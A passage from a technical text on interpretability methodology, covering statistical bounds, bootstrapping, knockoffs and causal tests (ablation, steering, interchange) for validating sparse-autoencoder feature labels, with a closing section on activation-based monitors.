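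The second calculation violates the theorem's assumption of independent sampling. The 1,000 sentences from 20 templates are not 39 independent texts, even if their average is about as precise as an average over 39 such texts. Treating the 20 template averages as the independent units is easier to justify, but it gives a bound of 1.16, which is wider than the whole range of AUROC.

The bound depends much less on the number of features, $M$, than on the number of independent texts, because $M$ appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 independent texts, going from 16,384 features to 34 million widens the bound only from 0.16 to 0.21. The bound also depends on how evenly the texts are split between those with and without an apology. If only one text in 1,000 contained an apology, the team would need about 250 times as many texts for the same bound, so a designed corpus has an advantage over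 a sample of natural text.

The bound is conservative because it must hold however the activations are distributed. For features that do not track the concept, a normal approximation with a Bonferroni correction gives about 0.085 with 1,000 independent texts, which is roughly half the bound.

### A set of labels instead of one

Yan and colleagues also propose a method that returns a set of possible labels. It makes $K$ new datasets by sampling from the original with replacement (bootstrapping) and finds the best label for each. It then adds labels to the set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for a chosen number of the $K$ results, such as 95 out of 100.

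One test of bootstrapping applied Network Dissection, an established labelling method, to image models. For neurons in ResNet-50, the most frequent label came up in 79% of bootstrap runs on average, and about two labels covered 90% of the runs. For ConvNeXt-Base, the figures were 28% and seven labels, so reporting a single label would have hidden a lot of uncertainty. Bootstrapping can reuse stored activations, and in one test with another labelling method, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time.

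The coverage guarantee rests on a simple argument. If the set accounts for $k$ of the $K$ runs and the right label is not in it, at least $k$ runs must have been wrong. If each run is wrong independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{set contains the right label})\ \ge\ \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{K}{i}p^i(1-p)^{K-i}$$

(The published formula ends the sum at $K-k-1$, which would make the guarantee weaker as the set grows. The argument leads to the version given here.)

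However, the runs all resample the same texts, so they are not independent. If those texts are unrepresentative, most of the runs may be wrong together. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of being wrong. With 100 independent runs, the chance that 95 or more are wrong is practically zero. If the runs can be wrong together, that chance could be as high as $0.20/0.95$, or 21%, and the guaranteed coverage falls from almost 100% to 79%.

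The theorem also requires the right label to be among the candidates and to beat every other label by some margin. On the original apology corpus, "apology" and "contains the word 'sorry'" describe the same sentences, so the margin is zero and the two labels would tie in every run. If ties always went to the label listed first, that label would win 100 times out of 100 and look perfectly stable.

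Since the apology team starts from a concept, it would bootstrap the ranking of features. Each run would draw ten apology templates and ten complaint templates with replacement, keep all their sentences, and repeat the search. The team would then report how often feature 9,310 ranks first. A typical run contains only six or seven different templates from each group. With so few templates, a simple bootstrap interval for the difference in means is roughly 12% too narrow.

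### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate without p-values. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial decoy that has the same relationships to the other features as the original but is made without looking at the labels. Swapping any features with their decoys must leave the joint distribution unchanged. A classifier then receives all the originals and all the decoys, and each feature gets the score

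$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight for the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight for the decoy. A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The procedure selects features with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

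$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le-\tau\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge\tau\}}\le q$$

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to sentiment in 4,096 film-review texts, using an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features. The method needs more texts than features, so the study kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This step did not use the sentiment labels, so it was not circular, but it could have removed rare features that track sentiment well. At $q=0.1$, the procedure selected 129 of the 512 features, those scoring at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored $-0.158$ or lower.

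The guarantee of a 10% false discovery rate depends on how closely the decoys resemble the real features. Enkhbayar generated the decoys from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero. One of the top ten features was active on only 5.2% of the texts. A normally distributed decoy doesn't resemble such a feature, so the real false discovery rate could differ from 10%.

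Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features carry no information about sentiment also does not follow, because a feature can miss the threshold for lack of data or because another feature carries the same information. Knockoffs test what a feature adds to the rest, so if an apology feature had split into two near copies, neither might pass. As further support, Enkhbayar reports that the selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores. This comparison is circular, because the scores determined which features were selected.

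Even with ideal decoys, the result would concern association only, and a "sorry" detector could pass.

### Variation in discovered circuits

Searches for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together, have the same problem. Researchers commonly score each connection, or edge, by replacing its value with its value on an altered prompt and measuring the change in the output. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges.

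Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the results vary on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. With exact calculations on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean, and it often exceeded the mean with a common gradient-based approximation.

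Méloux and colleagues then repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. It was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. They take this to mean that the general mechanism survives changes of wording better than changes of sample. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a bootstrap sample, which is to imitate a new dataset of the same size. The averages are also not strictly comparable, because one of the tasks had no paraphrases.

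Changing the method while keeping the data fixed could have a larger effect. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two circuits for choosing a later year, with 10 and 28 edges, shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). For the task with John and Mary, one pair shared one edge out of 14. But all the circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so this pair may show only that two poor circuits can differ.

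Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. A team that reports its 100 highest-ranked features could calculate the same index over resampled templates.

### What each interval leaves out

An interval reflects only the sources of variation that the researchers included when they calculated it. If they used the same dictionary throughout, for example, the interval doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different one.

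| Error estimate | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap over sentences within templates | Fillers | Templates, dictionary, checkpoint |
| Bootstrap over whole templates | Templates and their sentences | Dictionary, checkpoint |
| Yan and colleagues' bound | Independently sampled texts | Dictionary, checkpoint |
| Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap | Prompts in one dataset | Prompt design, search method, checkpoint |
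| Reappearance rate over retrained SAEs | Dictionary seed | SAE training data, checkpoint |
| Multi-Bootstrap | Model seeds and test items | Model design, training data |

Estimating the combined error from templates, dictionaries and model seeds requires a crossed study that includes several of each. Researchers can then use the generalisability formula to find which of the three most needs more samples. Most teams cannot afford to retrain the language model, but they can still bootstrap over templates, retrain the SAE a few times, and state that the result concerns one checkpoint.

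If the team had chosen feature 9,310 in advance, the 95% interval for its difference, allowing for templates, would run from about 3.0 to 6.0. Because the team found the feature through a search, an interval calculated this way is valid only on new templates.

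## What activation data can and cannot show about causes

Suppose feature 9,310 still responds to apologies on new templates, and the team wants to report that the model uses it to recognise apologies. For this to be true, an apology in the text must cause the feature to activate, and that activation must change the output, for instance by making "no problem" a more likely reply. A designed corpus can test experimentally whether apologies activate the feature, but it contains no evidence about whether the activation changes the output.

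### Two causal questions

If researchers rewrite a complaint as an apology and a feature's activation changes, the edit caused the change, because they control the text. But the edit may also have added the word "sorry", which could explain the change instead. A crossed corpus, which varies apologies and the word "sorry" independently across many templates, can reduce that doubt enough to support the claim that apologies activate the feature.

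Recordings cannot support the claim about the output in the same way, because the text influences the output through many other paths. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Suppose the logit of "no problem" is 3 higher after apologies than after complaints. The feature's activation is 4.5 higher, so

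$$3=4.5\,\theta+\delta$$

Here $\theta$ is the effect of one unit of the feature's activation, and $\delta$ is the effect of everything else that differs between the two texts. The feature could account for all of the difference ($\theta=0.67$, $\delta=0$) or none of it ($\theta=0$, $\delta=3$).

Recording more activations does not help researchers estimate $\theta$, the effect of a feature on the model's output. The model computes exactly one activation for a given text, so researchers never see the same text with the feature at two different values. Comparing different texts does not isolate the feature's effect, because changing the text also affects the output through other paths. To estimate $\theta$, researchers have to overwrite the activation and measure how the output changes.

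### The missing premises

The usual argument runs from "the feature is active when the concept is present" to "the model uses the feature for the concept". It needs at least four more premises:

1. The concept activates the feature, and not merely a cue that accompanies it.
2. Later parts of the model respond to the feature, so changing it changes the output.
3. The change in the output has to do with the concept. Removing the feature affects replies to apologies, for example, and does not simply make all text worse.
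4. The effect occurs at activation levels and in contexts that the model meets in ordinary use.

Activation data can test whether a feature detects a property, but not whether the feature affects the model's output. Token injection has the same limit because it edits the text rather than the feature. Even an excellent detector may not affect the output. Xun's probes were almost perfectly accurate on the Pythia models, yet steering along the probes' directions rarely changed the models' answers.

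### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

Three properties make "uses" more precise:

- A feature is sufficient for an effect if activating it produces the effect in a text without the concept.
- It is necessary if removing it from a text with the concept removes the effect.
- It is specific if changing it alters outputs related to the concept and leaves other outputs alone.

Each property comes in degrees and holds only for particular texts, outputs and sizes of edit. The common tests all change one feature's activation from $z_i$ to a new value $\tau$:

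$$h'=h+(\tau-z_i)\,d_i$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction.

| Intervention | New value $\tau$ | In the apology study | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero, or an average | Remove the feature from apologies and see whether "no problem" becomes less likely | Necessity |
| Steering | $z_i$ plus a chosen amount | Raise the feature on complaints and see whether "no problem" becomes more likely | Sufficiency |
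| Interchange | The feature's value in another text | Swap the values of an apology and a complaint | Sufficiency in one direction, necessity in the other |

An interchange intervention uses values that the model produces, so researchers don't have to choose an arbitrary dose. None of the three interventions can test whether an effect is specific unless researchers add controls, such as unrelated texts, unrelated outputs and random directions.

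A feature can be sufficient for an effect without being necessary, as can happen when two features do the same job. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found an extreme case in a toy model whose true concepts were known. Some pairs of concepts shared one direction, with opposite signs. An SAE activation cannot be negative, so the matching entry responded to one concept and stayed at zero for the other. Ablating it had no effect on the second concept because there was nothing to remove. Steering along the same direction with the right sign still controlled that concept, which an ablation test alone would have missed.

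### An early test of labels

In 2023, OpenAI researchers published GPT-4's explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring explanations. The neurons were active on 64% of the texts that their explanations picked out, and the explanations picked out only half of the texts on which the neurons were active.

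Huang and colleagues tested the neurons' causal effects by replacing their activations with those from a different prompt. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. If a set of neurons encodes the year, giving those neurons the values they take when the prompt says 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen based on their explanations influenced the answer about as much as randomly chosen ones.

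Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant tokens had much larger effects. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. Activation data were therefore useful for choosing where to intervene, even though the labels were not. But the interventions still involved hundreds of neurons at once, and the researchers found no task on which intervening on a single neuron changed the answer.

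### Detecting an input or changing an output

SAE features also differ in whether they mainly respond to the input or affect the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature an input score and an output score. For both, they listed the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if it were passed straight to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they steered the feature strongly on the prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the best-ranked token on the list rose in rank and probability.

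In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse, and few features scored high on both. Features in the middle layers, where the apology team recorded activations, tended to score low on both.

A feature with a low output score can still affect the model's output. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered it strongly, the model generated "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary", rather than generating "primary" itself.

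Output scores help with choosing features to steer. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, published scores for SAEs at two layers of Gemma-2-9B were 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues dropped features with output scores below 0.1 and got averages of 0.546 and 0.470, which they describe as a twofold to threefold improvement. But their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. Prompting the model to mention the concept scored higher than any of these, at about 1.07.

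*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that using output scores gave a similar gain in three models, by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it. The apology team ranked features by this kind of correlation.

A feature's label can describe the texts that activate it or its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of description in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. To test a description against outputs, they steered the feature and two random ones, then asked a language model which of the three sets of generated text the description fitted. Descriptions based on activating texts generally did worse on this test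 than descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes, but they did better at predicting which texts activate the feature. Combining both sources usually worked best. One feature needed both kinds of description because it was active on sentences about business competition and promoted the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features. They judged 41% of pairs similar and 13% unrelated, and in the remaining 46%, one description completed or generalised the other. The actual disagreement is probably greater, because they considered only descriptions that had passed both the input and output tests.

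### Fifteen features for names

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) followed a set of features from selection through intervention. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It got every baseline prompt right. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 such prompts, which used 16 names. For each name, at least one feature had a mean activation of 30 to 52 when the name was the answer and 0 to 7 when it was the repeated name.

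Ablating one of these features lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The effect was specific but too small to change GPT-2's answer. The right name's lead fell from 3.77 logits to 3.10, which cut the odds in its favour from about 43 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

Munigety then ablated the fifteen most selective features together. GPT-2 still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly, and Munigety concludes that the network has redundant ways of finding the name. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it sounds, because at least the top ten features each belong to a different name. On a typical prompt, the ablation therefore removes little more than the one feature for the right answer, and accuracy was also 98.4% after removing only one feature. A better test would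 remove everything that carries the same name.

The most selective features did not have the largest effects. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, and ablating it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. For "Jane" the ratio was only 19, but ablation caused a drop of 1.16 logits. Across ten features, selectivity and causal effect were correlated at −0.56. With so few features, the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.11, so this result does not support the assumption that more selective features have larger effects, though it does not establish that they have smaller ones.

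The features' roles also changed with the text. For eight names that were not in the SAE's training prompts, the most active feature was never one of the ten most selective. It was one of three others, including one that was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Munigety also reworded the prompts to "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". The original features stayed nearly as active as before, with means of 27 to 44, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 logits, the baseline in this part of the study, to 0.42. Activation on a new template therefore does not guarantee that the causal effect carries over.

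### Real effects that are not specific

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, chose the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentence, and ablated them together. If these features mark errors, ablating them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of grammatical ones.

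The study covered 13 types of error in six models, or 78 combinations. In 59 of them, ablation made ungrammatical sentences significantly more probable than removing random features did. It also left the probability of grammatical sentences stable at the same layer in only 7. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, for example, ablation raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263 and that of grammatical ones by 0.229.

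Only one combination met all three of the researchers' criteria, but the third criterion is stricter than its description. It is meant to test whether ablation affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, but the formula tests whether ungrammatical sentences are more probable than grammatical ones after ablation. Determiner-noun agreement in GPT-2 failed this criterion even though the gain was 0.185 for ungrammatical sentences and 0.046 for grammatical ones. The result of 7 out of 78 is better evidence that most of the chosen features are not specific to errors.

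In multiple-choice tests, features that predicted a behaviour also gave little control over it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, found that SAE features predicted two Gemma 3 models' wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. They screened out features that tracked the format, answer letter or topic, then edited the remaining candidates one at a time. Edits at the question and answer options corrected 0.19% of wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random active features. The direction of the effect was unstable when the template or the order of the options changed.

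They also adapted an existing method, HalluSAE, and found that 95.5% of its features failed their screen. For comparison, 59% of all features would fail if the four ranks were independent, because the screen rejects any feature that ranks above the 80th percentile on at least one of four possible confounds. HalluSAE's features shifted the models' preferences at the final token about eleven times as much as the screened features did, but did not correct detectably more answers.

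### The dose can change the label

Researchers often confirm a label by steering the feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried several strengths on a Qwen feature whose strongest texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". The table shows how often the model disclaimed having thoughts or feelings when asked about itself:

| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
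|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying a feature that simply promoted disclaimers should not make them rarer. At +500, many replies switched to a contemplative voice ("I ponder on the nature of thought"). Most were also repetitive, and only 12 of 96 met the researchers' standard for intact text, compared with 89 without steering, so the Qwen result partly reflects a breakdown in the model's output.

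A Gemma feature with a similar label gives cleaner evidence. Steering it at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies and increased a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The text was as varied as normal, and 88.9% of it was intact. Testing a single steering strength would have shown only part of what this feature does. How often such switches occur is unknown. A planned search of 50 Qwen features found no other convincing case, but it had little chance of finding a clean one because Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style.

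### How interventions mislead

An intervention can put the model into a state that no text would produce. The average activation vector on the Qwen prompts had a length of about 1,577, so a steering strength of 1,000 is a very large change. The model's response may provide little of the evidence about ordinary use that premise 4 requires. The apology team can limit this problem by keeping feature 9,310 within its range on real texts, or by swapping values between an apology and a matched complaint. Even a swap can create an unusual combination of values, because the rest of the vector still comes from the original text.

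Redundancy among features can hide the role of any one of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features one at a time at a strength of −500, and the model still wrote normal recipes and repair instructions. When they suppressed all three together at that strength, some of the text kept its layout but contained meaningless codes. A weak effect from ablating feature 9,310 alone would therefore not show that the model does not use it.

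Suppressing three features together also changes the activations more than suppressing one, so it needs a control that changes them by the same amount. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 texts when the three features were suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the activations about as much. Suppressing five other sets of three features never produced the codes, though it often produced loops of repeated text. On Llama, however, suppressing one feature did similar damage to suppressing three when the size of the change was matched, so part of the joint effect there came from the size of the change.

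Editing random directions also disrupts the model. In the Qwen comparison, it cut the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. In the multiple-choice study, random features moved the final-token preference more than the selected features (0.237 compared with 0.154). A comparison with only the unedited model would have made the smaller shift look specific to the selected features.

The measured effect of a feature also depends on the token where it is ablated. Researchers commonly ablate a feature at the token where it is most active, which can differ between dictionaries. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAE dictionaries from the same starting weights, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. On Gemma-2-2B, the most active token was the same in two dictionaries for only 13.9% of features. Differences between dictionaries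 in the size of a feature's effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance when each dictionary used its own tokens. When all six used the same tokens, Noël could not detect any variance from these differences. The apology team should choose a shared set of tokens before it compares dictionaries, and report which ones it used.

Ablation can even measure a fault in the SAE. Many models have massive activations, a few enormous values that put most of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs often rebuild this direction from several features that point only partly along it. Suppose the true vector is $(1.6,\,0)$ and the SAE writes it as

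$$(0.8,\;0.6)+(0.8,\,-0.6)$$

The second coordinates cancel, so removing one feature leaves $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has a sideways component that was never in the model. In four models, removing only the sideways part of the top features did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole features.

Such features can take up most of the top places in an importance ranking. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Delisle and Tan corrected this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share of top features with a match to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. The problem did not occur in the two Gemma 2 models or in SAEs with the older penalty on the sum of activations.

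### When detection is enough

Activation-based labels can be sufficient for monitoring, which requires only reliable detection. An apology monitor could work even if the model never used feature 9,310. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the name features lost half their causal effect, but all ten still separated the two groups of test prompts with an AUROC of 1.00.

The AUROC of 1.00 is weaker evidence than it seems because the negative prompts did not contain the name associated with the feature, so a text search for "Mary" would also have scored 1.00. A monitor that reads activations should have to outperform a tool that reads only the text. A harder test would use prompts in which "Mary" appears but is the wrong answer. The features' low average activations on repeated names suggest that they would do well on this test, but the reported AUROC does not measure that.

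A monitor also needs a threshold that still works on new text. At a fixed threshold, false positives rose from 1% to 3% with new places and objects and to 4% with the new sentence frame, while the AUROC stayed at 1.00. Suppose 2% of queries contain an error and the monitor catches all of them. At a false-positive rate of 4%, 1,000 queries would produce 20 correct alarms and about 39 false ones. Munigety could remove nearly all the false alarms by raising the threshold, but would then miss 1% of true cases.

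How to validate a monitor depends on what it is meant to detect. The team can check a monitor for apologies in a text against the text itself. To validate a monitor for what the model is about to do, they need examples of the model doing it and not doing it. Munigety estimates that the name monitor would cut the cost of errors in a customer-service system by 99.1%, but this estimate treats detecting a name as catching an error. GPT-2 made no errors on the baseline prompts, so there were none for the monitor to catch.

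Causal evidence still matters for monitoring if the model will change. When a behaviour does not depend on a feature, later training can stop the feature from activating and leave the behaviour intact. Developers who use such a feature to monitor the behaviour would have to retest the monitor after every update, on new examples of the behaviour.
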